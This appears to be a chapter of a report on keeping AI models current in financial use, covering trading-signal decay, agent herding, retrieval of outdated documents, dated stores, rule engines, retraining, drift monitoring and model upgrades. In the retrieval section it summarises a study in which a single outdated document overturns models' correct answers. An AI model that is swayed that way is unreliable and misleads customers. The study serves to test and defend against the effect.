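A trading signal can stop working because people use it. If a language model recognises good news before other investors do, its user can buy before the price has fully risen. When more traders use similar models, they buy sooner after the news, and less of the rise is left for each of them. Etchepare calls this signal decay in *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum*. It is a form of concept drift, because the same headline now predicts a smaller later return.

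Wang's backtest includes a cost for each order's effect on the price, σ√(q/V), where σ is the stock's daily volatility, q the size of the order and V the average daily trading volume. Applying this formula to the combined orders of everyone using a signal can illustrate the process. For example, a headline might signal a further rise of 0.50% in a stock with a daily volatility of 2%.

| Combined orders as a share of daily volume | Rise caused by the orders | Profit left before other costs |
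|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| 4% | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| 6.25% | 0.50% | none |

A backtest with a small account misses most of this effect because it includes only that account's orders. The model's weights may be unchanged, and it may still interpret every headline correctly, but its trades no longer make money. Retraining on recent data could lower its return forecasts but wouldn't restore the old profit.

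Evidence that language models have already weakened headline signals is limited. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk cite a 2023 study by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang in which ChatGPT's scores predicted returns better than traditional providers' scores did. If wide use has since weakened such signals, later returns should be lower. But Gao and colleagues' headline classifications predicted larger next-day returns in 2024 than in earlier years, and Yan and colleagues' unbiased results with the PIT models were stable from 2014 to 2024.

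Glasserman and Lin's returns from web headlines fell after September 2021. Because their data ended in December 2022, only a month after ChatGPT's release, use of ChatGPT can't explain much of that fall. A decline in returns alone therefore doesn't show that AI caused it.

Wang found little profit left by 2026 in trading on news about large US companies. An hour after a headline appeared, the remaining price move was not measurably above zero. Agents also earned about as much without headlines (a difference of 0.3 percentage points, 95% interval from 3.4 lower to 2.7 higher). These results fit a market that reacts quickly to news, but prices of large companies may have reacted just as fast before language models existed. To measure whether profit from news has eroded, a researcher would need to follow the same signal for several years and compare its returns with the amount of money trading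 on it.

### Herding when prices move suddenly

Agents that share a model, instructions or data may also trade in the same direction at the same time. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of DX Terminal Pro's 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two accounts' portfolios, measured as the number of tokens they had in common divided by the number either held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Part of this increase may have occurred because the platform eliminated some tokens during the contest, which left fewer to choose from.

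Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. That threshold is not far above normal activity, since the platform recorded about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, or roughly eight per token every ten minutes. A stronger example of a cascade is one sell-off in which the agents made 438 sales, typically less than ten seconds apart.

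Showing agents the same market information can produce herding even when users give them different instructions. DXAP showed each agent nine assets that had risen, fallen or traded the most. Those nine accounted for 46.5% of new positions, against 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random. The third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, attracted about 1.75 times as many purchases as would be expected from the fourth-biggest, which was not. Firms that use different language models but the same market display could therefore still make the same trades.

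Results from small cryptocurrency markets may not carry over to stocks, where the agents would be a small part of a much larger market. The closest evidence for stocks is Wang's simulation of the 2020 crash, in which agents cut their average allocation to stocks from 69% to 14%. Their simulated sales could not affect the historical prices. If similar agents managed a large share of real money, the same selling would push prices down further, which could lead other agents to sell.

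## Tests of ways to keep answers current

Trading agents receive current prices before every decision, but a chatbot answering tax questions may rely only on what it learned in training. A firm can give the model current documents, connect it to software that holds current figures, change its weights, or have it decline to answer when information is missing.

### How retrieval works

Before retrieval, software divides the firm's documents into passages and indexes them. A keyword index records which words occur in each passage. A vector index stores an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. For each question, the software looks for the best matches, and a second model (a reranker) may reorder them. The language model then answers from the top few passages.

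When Congress raised the SALT cap to $40,000, a firm with such a system could add the new law to its index without changing the model. But the old documents were still in the index, and a passage that gives the cap as $10,000 matches a question about the cap just as closely as one that gives it as $40,000.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a search returns old documents. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 and turned the changes into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. Their search engine held both versions of every article.

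| Ranking method | Current document in top five | Outdated document in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 87.1% of questions | 88.4% |
| Keywords, with a penalty for older documents | 70.2% | 49.5% |

The penalty kept out many outdated documents, but it also pushed the current document out of the top five for about one question in six. A document's age is a poor guide to whether it is outdated because, as *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out, a page from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022. The test was hard because the old documents were earlier versions of the same articles and nearly identical to the new ones. Tax guidance has the same problem, since each year's instructions repeat most of the previous year's text.

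### What the model does with an old document

Ouyang and colleagues also gave models the passages directly, with dates, and told them to prefer the most recent information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly and 4.3% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. With one current and one outdated passage, it answered 83.0% correctly and 10.1% wrongly.

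The order of the passages also affected accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B got 90.1% right with the newest passage first and 75.1% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse, getting 42.1% right with the newest passage first and 70.0% with it last. A firm that tunes the order for one model may therefore have to change it when the provider replaces that model.

An outdated document can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medical guidance, law, software and platform policies. They then added one outdated document to questions that each model had answered correctly on its own, which overturned 30% of one Llama model's answers and 37% of one Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. A firm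 might well give that instruction to stop a model from relying on stored knowledge, but doing so would make every outdated document in the index more harmful.

Newer models are not immune. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after receiving one outdated document.

In the same study, models rarely made the opposite error of ignoring a current document and repeating their stored answer. They followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. The documents were clear and addressed the question directly, so models may do worse with a long filing or with several passages that disagree.

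Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can work out from dates that a document no longer applies. They showed four models the same old guidance twice, once with a question dated while the guidance was valid and once with a question dated later. The dates alone changed few answers. When the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved less. The models only had to choose between two answers, which is easier than writing one, but the result suggests that a passage labelled "applies to tax years 2018 to 2024" is safer than one labelled "published in January 2018".

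### A store with two kinds of date

A firm can label passages this way only if its document store records when each rule applies. Database designers call this period valid time and distinguish it from transaction time, the period during which the database held the record as true. A store that records both is called bitemporal. According to *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the 2011 version of SQL, the standard database language, supports both, but most applications make little use of them.

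Suppose a tax firm entered the $10,000 cap in January 2018 and the new law on July 7, 2025, three days after it took effect. Leaving out tax years after 2025, its store would contain these records:

| Cap | Applies to tax years | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2018–2025 | January 2, 2018 | July 7, 2025 |
| $10,000 | 2018–2024 | July 7, 2025 | still current |
| $40,000 | 2025 | July 7, 2025 | still current |

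For a customer amending a 2024 return, the software looks for a current record that covers 2024 and finds $10,000. For a 2025 return it finds $40,000. If a customer later complains about advice from March 2025, the firm can look up the store's contents for that month, which listed $10,000 for 2025, the law at the time. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes this kind of lookup as reconstructing what the system would have answered in the past, rather than what was true then.

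The store must also distinguish a change in the law from a mistake in the record. *TGMS* (2026) has separate operations for the two. The 2025 act changed the law, so the new record removes tax year 2025 from the period the old record covers. The passage that the IRS withdrew from its 2026 form was a mistake, so the firm would replace the record containing it and keep the old version as evidence of what the firm had relied on.

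Retroactive laws need more care because they apply to dates before they were in force. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a system that stores when a legal text was formally valid separately from when it applied. A search for the law in force on January 15, 2025 finds the $10,000 cap, but state tax paid that day falls under the $40,000 cap because the act covers the whole year. A model that searches by payment date would retrieve the wrong rule even if the stored laws are accurate. The system also uses the present date when the model supplies none, so if the model leaves out the year in a question about 2024, the system searches the wrong date.

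Most trials of such stores so far come from their developers. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested one on changing software code and settings. When the model had to answer, ordinary retrieval gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for a system that removed replaced values before the search. That system used exact labels to match old and new values. Versions that relied on similar wording gave old values 25% to 60% of the time, even when the model could decline to answer. A tax store would need an exact label such as "federal SALT cap, joint return", and it would have to keep the old amount because people still amend earlier returns.

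*VersionRAG* (2025) reports 90% accuracy for its own system on documents with several versions, against 58% for standard retrieval. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that a system can give fewer outdated answers by refusing more often, so a fair test also needs to report how many questions the system answers correctly.

### Finding the right year in company filings

Company accounts need dates for a similar reason. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) explains that annual reports repeat earlier years' figures under the current year's line items, so a data store can hold two versions of the figures for one year. *Towards Temporal-Aware Multi-Modal Retrieval Augmented Generation in Finance* (2025) describes an index that attaches a date to every company and relationship it extracts.

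*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests on filings. It has 7,500 questions about 2,472 filings by 43 US-listed companies from 2020 to 2025. The table shows the share of answers that were fully correct.

| Type of question | Human experts | GPT-5 given the right passages | GPT-5 with the best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in one passage | 92.4% | 43.0% | 26.2% |
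| Comparison of companies | 82.7% | 43.6% | 10.8% |
| One company over several years | 85.9% | 43.5% | 18.8% |

Poor search accounts for much of the gap, but GPT-5 missed more than half of the questions even with the right passages. The strict marking counted incomplete answers as misses even if they contained no factual errors. Such answers made up 31.6% of GPT-5's answers to the multi-year questions when it had the right passages. The tests with search used smaller samples, which left out the comparison and multi-year questions that needed the most passages.

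On multi-year questions, keyword search found passages from the correct year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a vector index built with a finance model. A year such as "2022" is a distinctive keyword, but a vector index matches passages by meaning, and two annual reports by the same company can be very similar in meaning. Combining the two methods and reranking the results found fewer of the needed passages than reranked keyword search (36.7% against 44.3% in the top ten). Yet GPT-5 answered more of the multi-year questions correctly with the combined method (18.8% against 12.4%). A firm should therefore judge a search method by the final answers as well as by the passages it finds.

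Always preferring the newest document would also cause errors. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) describes a system that was asked about a company's disclosures for fiscal year 2025. It found the right filing but answered from later news about export controls. The system revises its own rules after errors, and it then adopted a rule to prefer evidence from the period in the question.

### Does search solve the problem or move it?

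Supporters of search can point to how readily models use current documents. Critics can reply that models use outdated ones almost as readily, so the errors move from the weights to the document store. A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Let u be the share of questions a model gets wrong from stored knowledge, s the share for which the search returns only an outdated document, and p the share of correct answers that such a document overturns. If the model always follows a current document, and an outdated one never corrects a wrong answer, the error rate with search is

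s × (u + (1 − u)p).

Suppose search returns a wrong document 20% of the time (s), and the model follows a wrong document 37% of the time when it already knows the right answer (p). If a rule changed after training, the model gets every question about it wrong without search, and search cuts the error rate from 100% to 20%. If the model already answers 95% of questions correctly without search, search raises the error rate from 5% to 8%. Instructing the model to follow documents raises p to 75%, which brings the error rate in this second case to about 15%.

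Search therefore solves most of the problem for facts newer than the model, and the rest depends on the documents searched. A firm can find and correct a bad document much more easily than a bad association in billions of weights. Searching only when a probe or classifier indicates that the model's own answer may be out of date would avoid some of the harm that search does to answers that were already right.

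### Live data feeds and rule engines

For company figures and prices, a firm can connect the model to a database instead of a collection of documents. The model turns the question into a request that names the company, the measure and the period, and the database returns a number.

Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, tested this with 500 questions about company figures. They work for Daloopa, the company that supplied the data.

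| Model, with extended reasoning | Web search only | Web search and data feed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% correct | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |

Claude's low score without the feed is partly due to its search tool, which returned short extracts instead of full pages. Claude also ended without an answer on 55% of the questions. The comparison favours the feed because the correct answers came from the same database as the feed. All the questions were about figures already in that database, so the test can't measure how quickly new results reach users.

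Most of the remaining errors involved dates. When Claude had both the feed and extended reasoning, 29 of its 46 errors came from requesting data for the wrong period. One question asked for the low end of the revenue forecast that Domo, a software company, made in March 2021 for the first quarter of fiscal 2022. The answer was $56.5 million, but a common mistake was to request data for that quarter and get $60 million, which Domo announced later, because the feed listed forecasts under the period when the company made them. The feed also labelled the year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, while the models treated it as 2023. Kim and Huang suggest that clearer documentation would prevent many of these errors.

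A rule engine does the same for calculations. It is ordinary software in which specialists maintain the tax formulas and the amounts for each year. The model picks out the tax year, filing status, income and taxes paid, and passes them to the engine. For a couple with an income of $550,000 and $36,000 in state and local taxes, the engine would calculate a 2025 cap of $25,000 and return that as the deduction, and the model would only have to explain the result.

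An engine that still uses last year's amounts also gives outdated answers, but the firm can correct them for every customer with one update and check that update against worked examples. The main risk is that the model passes the wrong inputs to the engine. The date errors in *FinRetrieval* suggest that the tax year needs particular care, and the software could ask the customer to confirm it before calculating. The engine also can't handle cases its rules don't cover.

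### Continued pretraining

A developer can also update the stored knowledge through continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on newer text with the same next-token method as before. The same weights support old and new knowledge, so adjusting them to fit new text can make the model worse on old text. Developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing in some of the earlier text, a method called replay.

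Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested these methods on 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on the first month and then updated them one month at a time. The table compares each method's perplexity (lower is better) with that of a model trained on all the months together.

| Training method | Perplexity on earlier months | Perplexity on the latest month |
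|---|---|---|
| New text only | 8.5% higher | 1.1% lower |
| Half new text, half earlier text | 0.7% higher | 0.7% higher |
| New model from scratch about every two years | 0.3% lower | 3.8% higher |

Replaying earlier text prevented most of the forgetting and only slightly worsened results on new text. The monthly updates also needed 2.6 times less computation than training the series of new models. But the best mix depended on the subject. Replay improved results on documentation for NumPy, a software library released in 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, which dates from 2016, because much of the earlier text was written before PyTorch existed. Models used in finance need both older and recent knowledge. Replay would help a model remember the $10,000 SALT cap for 2024, but the replayed text would also contain many more pages with that figure than with the newer $40,000 cap.

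Perplexity doesn't show how many answers an update corrects, and the researchers found that accuracy tests at this scale were too noisy to use. Models may also take a long time to learn new facts. They sometimes did best on a month's Wikipedia facts years after training on that month's crawl, perhaps because later crawls still contained those facts. A single monthly update after July 2025 might therefore not have replaced the old cap.

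How often a developer needs to update a model depends on how quickly the facts change. Suppose a developer updates a model every month and takes two months to train and test each version. New facts would then take about two and a half months on average to reach users. If a company reports earnings every three months, the model's latest figure would be outdated about 83% of the time. The same delay would matter much less for the 2025 tax act, because most people didn't file their 2025 returns until 2026.

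### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact without further training on large amounts of text. One common method treats a table of weights, W, as a lookup. When the network reads "the SALT cap", it produces a list of numbers k, and multiplying it by W gives an output that helps make "$10,000" probable. The editor finds an output v that makes "$40,000" probable instead and changes the weights to

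W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

Here C describes how the inputs to W usually vary, and this choice of u keeps the effect on other inputs small. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edited table produces the new output for this phrase.

The edit may not update related facts, because the network can produce them from different inputs and different weights. After the edit, the model might give $40,000 for a joint return but still give $5,000, instead of the new $20,000, for a married person filing separately. It might also advise a couple not to itemise, because it learned that advice from years of articles about the old cap. The edit can also change answers that should stay the same. If k barely depends on the year, the model may start to give $40,000 for 2024.

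Choosing which weights to edit is also difficult. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the place where researchers locate a fact in a model isn't necessarily the best place to edit it. Editing also requires access to the weights, which a bank that rents its model usually doesn't have. Editing may suit a few isolated facts, such as a new chief executive's name, but not a tax act, which changes too many connected answers at once.

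### Declining to answer

When no current answer is available, a model can decline to give one. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 24 models do this when the annual report they need is missing or the document they receive is irrelevant. The test, FailSafeQA, has 220 examples and also measures how often a model gives acceptable answers to every version of a question, including those with misspellings or badly scanned reports.

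| Model | Acceptable answers to every version | Declined with an irrelevant document | Declined with no document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin | 83% | 95% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85% | 89% | 68% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 51% | 22% |

The researchers work for Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin, the model with the best overall score. The tested models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may decline more readily, as GPT-6 Astra did on *FinCutBench*. Models did worse when asked to write something, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. OpenAI's o3-mini declined properly 63% of the time on questions and 27% of the time on writing tasks.

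Ordinary software can detect a missing document before the model sees the question. An outdated document is harder to catch because it is relevant and seems to contain the answer. A model could get a perfect score on FailSafeQA and still answer $10,000 from an old tax guide. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, models often gave confident wrong answers when they had only an outdated passage, and gave fewer when they had neither the outdated passage nor the current one.

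Declining to answer can also cost the customer money. Suppose a correct answer saves a customer $100 in adviser's fees and a wrong one costs $4,320, the extra tax in the SALT example. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 4,320/4,420, or about 98%. The threshold would be much lower if a wrong answer cost much less.

A refusal can also lead to another search. In *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (2025), a model checks whether the documents contain enough information. If they don't, it lists what is missing and writes a new search query. For a question such as "What is the SALT cap?", the missing information may be the tax year, which only the customer can supply.

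### Costs, delays and limits

The remedies suit different kinds of change. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Main cost | Delay after a change | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Maintaining the documents | Minutes to days | Published rules and facts | Old documents remain searchable |
| Dated store | Entering and checking dates | Until someone records the change | Rules that differ by year | Missing or wrong dates |
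| Data feed | Subscription | Seconds to days | Prices, rates and earnings | Requests for the wrong period |
| Rule engine | Specialists to maintain the rules | Until the next software update | Tax and other fixed calculations | Wrong inputs |
| Continued pretraining | Computing and retesting | Months | Broad changes in language and general knowledge | Forgetting and slow learning of new facts |
| Knowledge editing | Testing for side effects | Hours to days | A few isolated facts | Related answers may stay old |
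| Refusal | Unanswered questions | None | Cases where information is clearly missing | Misses outdated documents |

For SALT questions, a sensible system would take the amount from a rule engine, draw the explanation from a store of dated documents, and ask for the tax year if the customer leaves it out. Retraining the model would add little, because the answer would no longer depend on the figure the model learned in training.

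None of these remedies can restore a trading signal that no longer exists. Current headlines and financial statements do not help if prices already reflect them.

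## Monitoring a model in use

A tax assistant built on a rule engine and dated documents can still go wrong after launch, for example if somebody forgets to enter a new cap in the engine or the provider replaces the model. A firm can watch for such problems in four places.

| What to measure | Example for a tax assistant | When it is available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | State and local taxes that customers pay | Immediately | A new law can change the right answer for the same customers |
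| Outputs | Share of answers that recommend itemising | Immediately | Wrong answers can look like earlier right ones |
| Outcomes | Amended returns and complaints | Months or years later | Many customers never discover the error |
| The outside world | New tax laws and IRS corrections | On publication | Someone has to connect each change to the model |

Steady outputs can mean that a model has missed a change. After the 2025 act raised the SALT cap, for example, more households should have itemised, so a flat share of answers recommending itemising would have been a reason to investigate. The model's confidence is a poor warning sign because it is often high for outdated answers.

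### Comparing today's inputs with the original ones

Banks have long monitored the inputs of credit scorecards, which turn a borrower's details into a probability of default. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts customers into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the share of customers in a bin when the bank built the model and a is the share now. Every term is zero or positive, so changes in different bins can't cancel out.

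Suppose a firm tests its tax assistant mostly on customers in low-tax states and then opens the service to everyone.

| State and local taxes paid | Share in testing (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| $10,000 to $40,000 | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Over $40,000 | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |

The index is about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to a proposal by Lewis. The firm's result falls between the two thresholds, so it counts as a small change, although the share of customers who pay more than the old $10,000 cap has risen from 30% to 50%.

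The thresholds also don't adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of customers roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With ten equal bins and 100 customers, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. With 10,000 customers, even an index of 0.002 would be statistically significant, though a shift that small would rarely matter. The index also becomes infinite if a bin that was empty in testing now contains customers. This could happen each January at a firm that sorts questions by tax year.

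A high value doesn't show what caused it. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, a new lender that checks everyone's credit for marketing adds an enquiry to every file. A scorecard that counts enquiries would then rate customers as riskier even though nothing about them had changed.

A low index value does not rule out concept drift. If the same customers had used the tax assistant before and after July 2025, the index would have been zero even though many of the right answers had changed.

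### Outcomes that arrive too late

Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal concept drift, but the outcomes may take a long time to arrive. Lenders typically define default as three missed payments within 12 months. If a scorecard becomes less accurate in January, the bank won't have complete results for that month's loans until the following January, by which time it will have made another year of loans.

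Even then, the result may be unclear. Suppose the scorecard predicts a 5% default rate for 100 loans and the true rate has doubled to 10%. An alarm set three standard errors above the prediction would need at least 12 defaults. With 10 expected, it would sound only about 30% of the time. Missed first payments would give an earlier warning, but some borrowers who miss one will catch up.

Market outcomes arrive much faster. In the earlier example of a bank's risk model, tripled volatility raised the share of days with losses beyond the limit from 1% to 21.9%. If volatility had not changed, three such losses within 21 trading days would happen only about 0.1% of the time. After the change, the third would come in about 14 trading days on average. Counting these losses reveals the problem quickly because the change is so large, but evidence that a trading strategy has stopped working takes years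 to accumulate.

### Why a weekly score misses changed rules

A firm can get faster feedback on factual answers by testing the model itself. Suppose a bank has 200 rules and writes one new question about each of them every week. It expects the model to answer 95% correctly and plots the weekly score on a control chart, which has limits that the score should rarely cross by chance. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the standard limits for a proportion as

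p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.95 and n = 200, the standard error is 1.54 percentage points and the lower limit is 90.4%. The alarm sounds when the model gets 180 or fewer of the 200 answers right. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in seven years.

Now five of the rules change and the model gives the old answer on all five. It still answers 95% of the other 195 questions correctly, so its expected score is

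195 × 0.95 / 200 = 92.6%.

The alarm has about a 7% chance of sounding in any given week and about a 41% chance of not sounding for a whole quarter. Throughout that time, every customer who asks about one of the five rules gets a wrong answer. If the bank reuses its 200 questions and the model answers them the same way each time, the score could settle near 92.6% and never trigger the alarm.

The bank could add a rule that looks for patterns over several weeks. NCSS's *P Charts* warns that such rules catch smaller shifts but cause more false alarms. One version raises an alarm after eight consecutive weeks below the expected 95%. It would catch the five changed rules in the first eight weeks about 55% of the time, but only after two months of wrong answers.

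Asking more questions is an expensive solution. If a share w of the questions concerns changed rules, the score falls by 0.95w. For an even chance of an alarm in one week, this fall has to equal three standard errors:

0.95w = 3√(0.95 × 0.05/n).

With w = 2.5%, the bank would need about 760 questions a week. Writing questions specifically about the rules that have changed would increase w and take much less work.

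### A register of rule changes

To do that, the bank needs a register in which each change has its own entry. An entry would record the source, the date the change took effect, the period it covers, the old and new answers, and the systems that use them. It would also link to a set of test questions. The SALT entry might have these:

| Question | Right answer | Outdated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cap for a joint return, 2025 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
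| Cap for a married person filing separately, 2025 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Cap for a joint return with an income of $550,000, 2025 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Should a couple with $36,000 in state and local taxes, $9,000 in mortgage interest and $3,000 in gifts itemise for 2025? | Yes | No |
| Cap for a joint return, 2026 | $40,400 | No cap |
| Cap for a joint return, 2024 | $10,000 | None |

The last question checks that an update hasn't changed the answer for 2024.

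A model that still follows the old law will miss all of the first five questions. If the bank sets an alarm for three or more misses, a model that knows the new law and makes independent errors on 5% of questions would trigger it about 0.1% of the time. The real rate would be higher because errors on questions about the same rule tend to occur together, but many of the extra alarms would result from genuine errors. For five changed rules, the bank needs 25 such questions instead of 760.

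The test is less reliable when the model gives the old answer only sometimes, perhaps because its search sometimes finds an old page. If the model gets each question wrong 60% of the time, one run would trigger the alarm 68% of the time, and two independent runs would trigger it about 90% of the time.

Recording the old answer also lets the bank count outdated answers separately from invented ones and use software to scan live conversations for the old figure. An answer that mentions SALT, 2025 and $10,000 might still be correct for someone with a very high income, so a person or the rule engine would have to check it.

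The bank should run the questions when a law passes and again whenever it changes the documents, the rule engine or the model. The register should also include less obvious changes, such as the IRS's correction to its 2026 form and Virginia's adoption in 2026 of the federal caps for 2025 returns. Interest rates and earnings change too often for anyone to write the questions by hand, but software can generate them from a data feed.

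The register misses any change that nobody notices. The 200 questions asked each week are still useful for finding broad failures, such as a broken search index. A specialist could also check the answers to a random sample of customers' questions against official sources and count the errors caused by changes missing from the register. Trading and risk models still depend on statistical alarms, because no register can list changes in market behaviour.

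### When the provider changes the model

Providers often offer a model under two kinds of name. A dated name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, refers to one version, while an undated alias, such as gpt-5-mini, can later point to a newer one. Using the dated name, called version pinning, gives the firm time to test a replacement before switching.

A bank can pin a model version only until the provider retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer asked whether moving from the dated gpt-5-mini to the alias was a safe response to the version's planned shutdown on December 11, 2026. A bank that moved to the alias would give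 up control over when the model changes.

The service behind a pinned model name may still change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because the provider processes several customers' requests together, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only changes far outside a service's usual variation.

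They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. Of these, 34 were to models with publicly available weights, which many companies host. They found none on OpenAI's 19 services, but they had observed those for only 6.9 years combined, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 detectable changes per service a year. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

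A detected change may come from new hardware or software and have no effect on the answers that matter to a bank. But the check would cost only about $0.14 a year for a service priced like GPT-4.1, so a firm can afford to use it to trigger its fuller tests. The check needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The method searches for prompts whose output changes noticeably when the model changes slightly, then sends them repeatedly.

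### Testing an upgrade

A newer model can have a higher average score and still miss questions the old one answered correctly. If the old model gets 190 of 200 questions right and the new one gets 192, the upgrade may have corrected ten errors and introduced eight.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five upgrades within families of small public models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on one set of programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems its predecessor had solved.

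The prompt can also affect how many correct answers are lost when a model is upgraded. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a search result is relevant. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 lost 4.8% of the previously correct judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Neither study used financial tasks, so a bank would have to measure the effect on its own tasks.

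*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that firms keep a fixed set of important cases and past failures, rerun it whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes, and then accept or reverse the change. In finance, the answer key has to be updated when the law changes, even if the questions stay the same. A key from early 2025 would mark $40,000 as a new error and $10,000 as correct. The rule-change register can prevent this by listing the test answers that each new law affects.

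The tests should also cover output format. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version of Claude wrote JavaScript when asked for Python and another wrapped its output in extra data. Either behavior could break the software that passes a customer's figures to a rule engine.

Firms need to start adapting their prompts to a new model early. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months the first time it did this, which would use up nearly all of a 60-day notice period. Tursio says it later cut the work to a couple of weeks with a structured process of testing the prompts, rewriting those that failed and testing again.

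Running each question once before and once after an upgrade exaggerates the losses. If a model answers every question correctly 95% of the time, 4.75% of the questions will pass the first run and fail the second by chance. On 200 questions, that is nine or ten apparent losses from a model that hasn't changed. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider made an unannounced change. Without repeated runs on each day, ordinary variation explains the result equally well.

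### Two meanings of "drift"

Some research on repeated runs also uses "drift", which can cause confusion. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, use it for differences between answers to the same prompt. Their study didn't follow a model over time, and they state that they measured repeatability rather than correctness. A model that wrongly gave $10,000 as the 2025 SALT cap in every run would get a perfect score.

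Researchers ran five models on questions about bank filings, database queries and client summaries, with 16 runs for each condition. At temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable token, IBM's Granite-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B produced identical text every time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a consistency of only 12.5%. The researchers conclude that models with 7 to 8 billion weights are better suited to regulated work than much larger ones.

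The results don't isolate the effect of model size. The models came from different developers, and Llama-3.3-70B was perfectly consistent on two of the three tasks at temperature zero. The main measure also counts a harmless change of wording as inconsistent. Even when all sixteen runs are identical, the true consistency could be as low as about 81%. The researchers work for IBM, whose own model was in the top group. Their laboratory test doesn't show how often inconsistent answers reach a bank's customers.

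A model's average score can stay nearly the same across repeated tests while its individual conclusions vary much more. *QuantEval* (2026) repeated a test of financial questions three times, and the models' average scores varied by less than one percentage point. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed 20 artificial datasets in which nothing predicted returns. Three runs on the same data reached the same conclusion for 85% of the datasets with GPT-5.6 Sol, and for 70% to 80% with two other recent models.

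An agent can also reach the same decision in different ways. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gave agents made-up problems with financial data. Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision across three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case with a negative trade price, the agent chose to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called the tool that alerts a person only in the first. The agreement figures may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't read the agent's decision.

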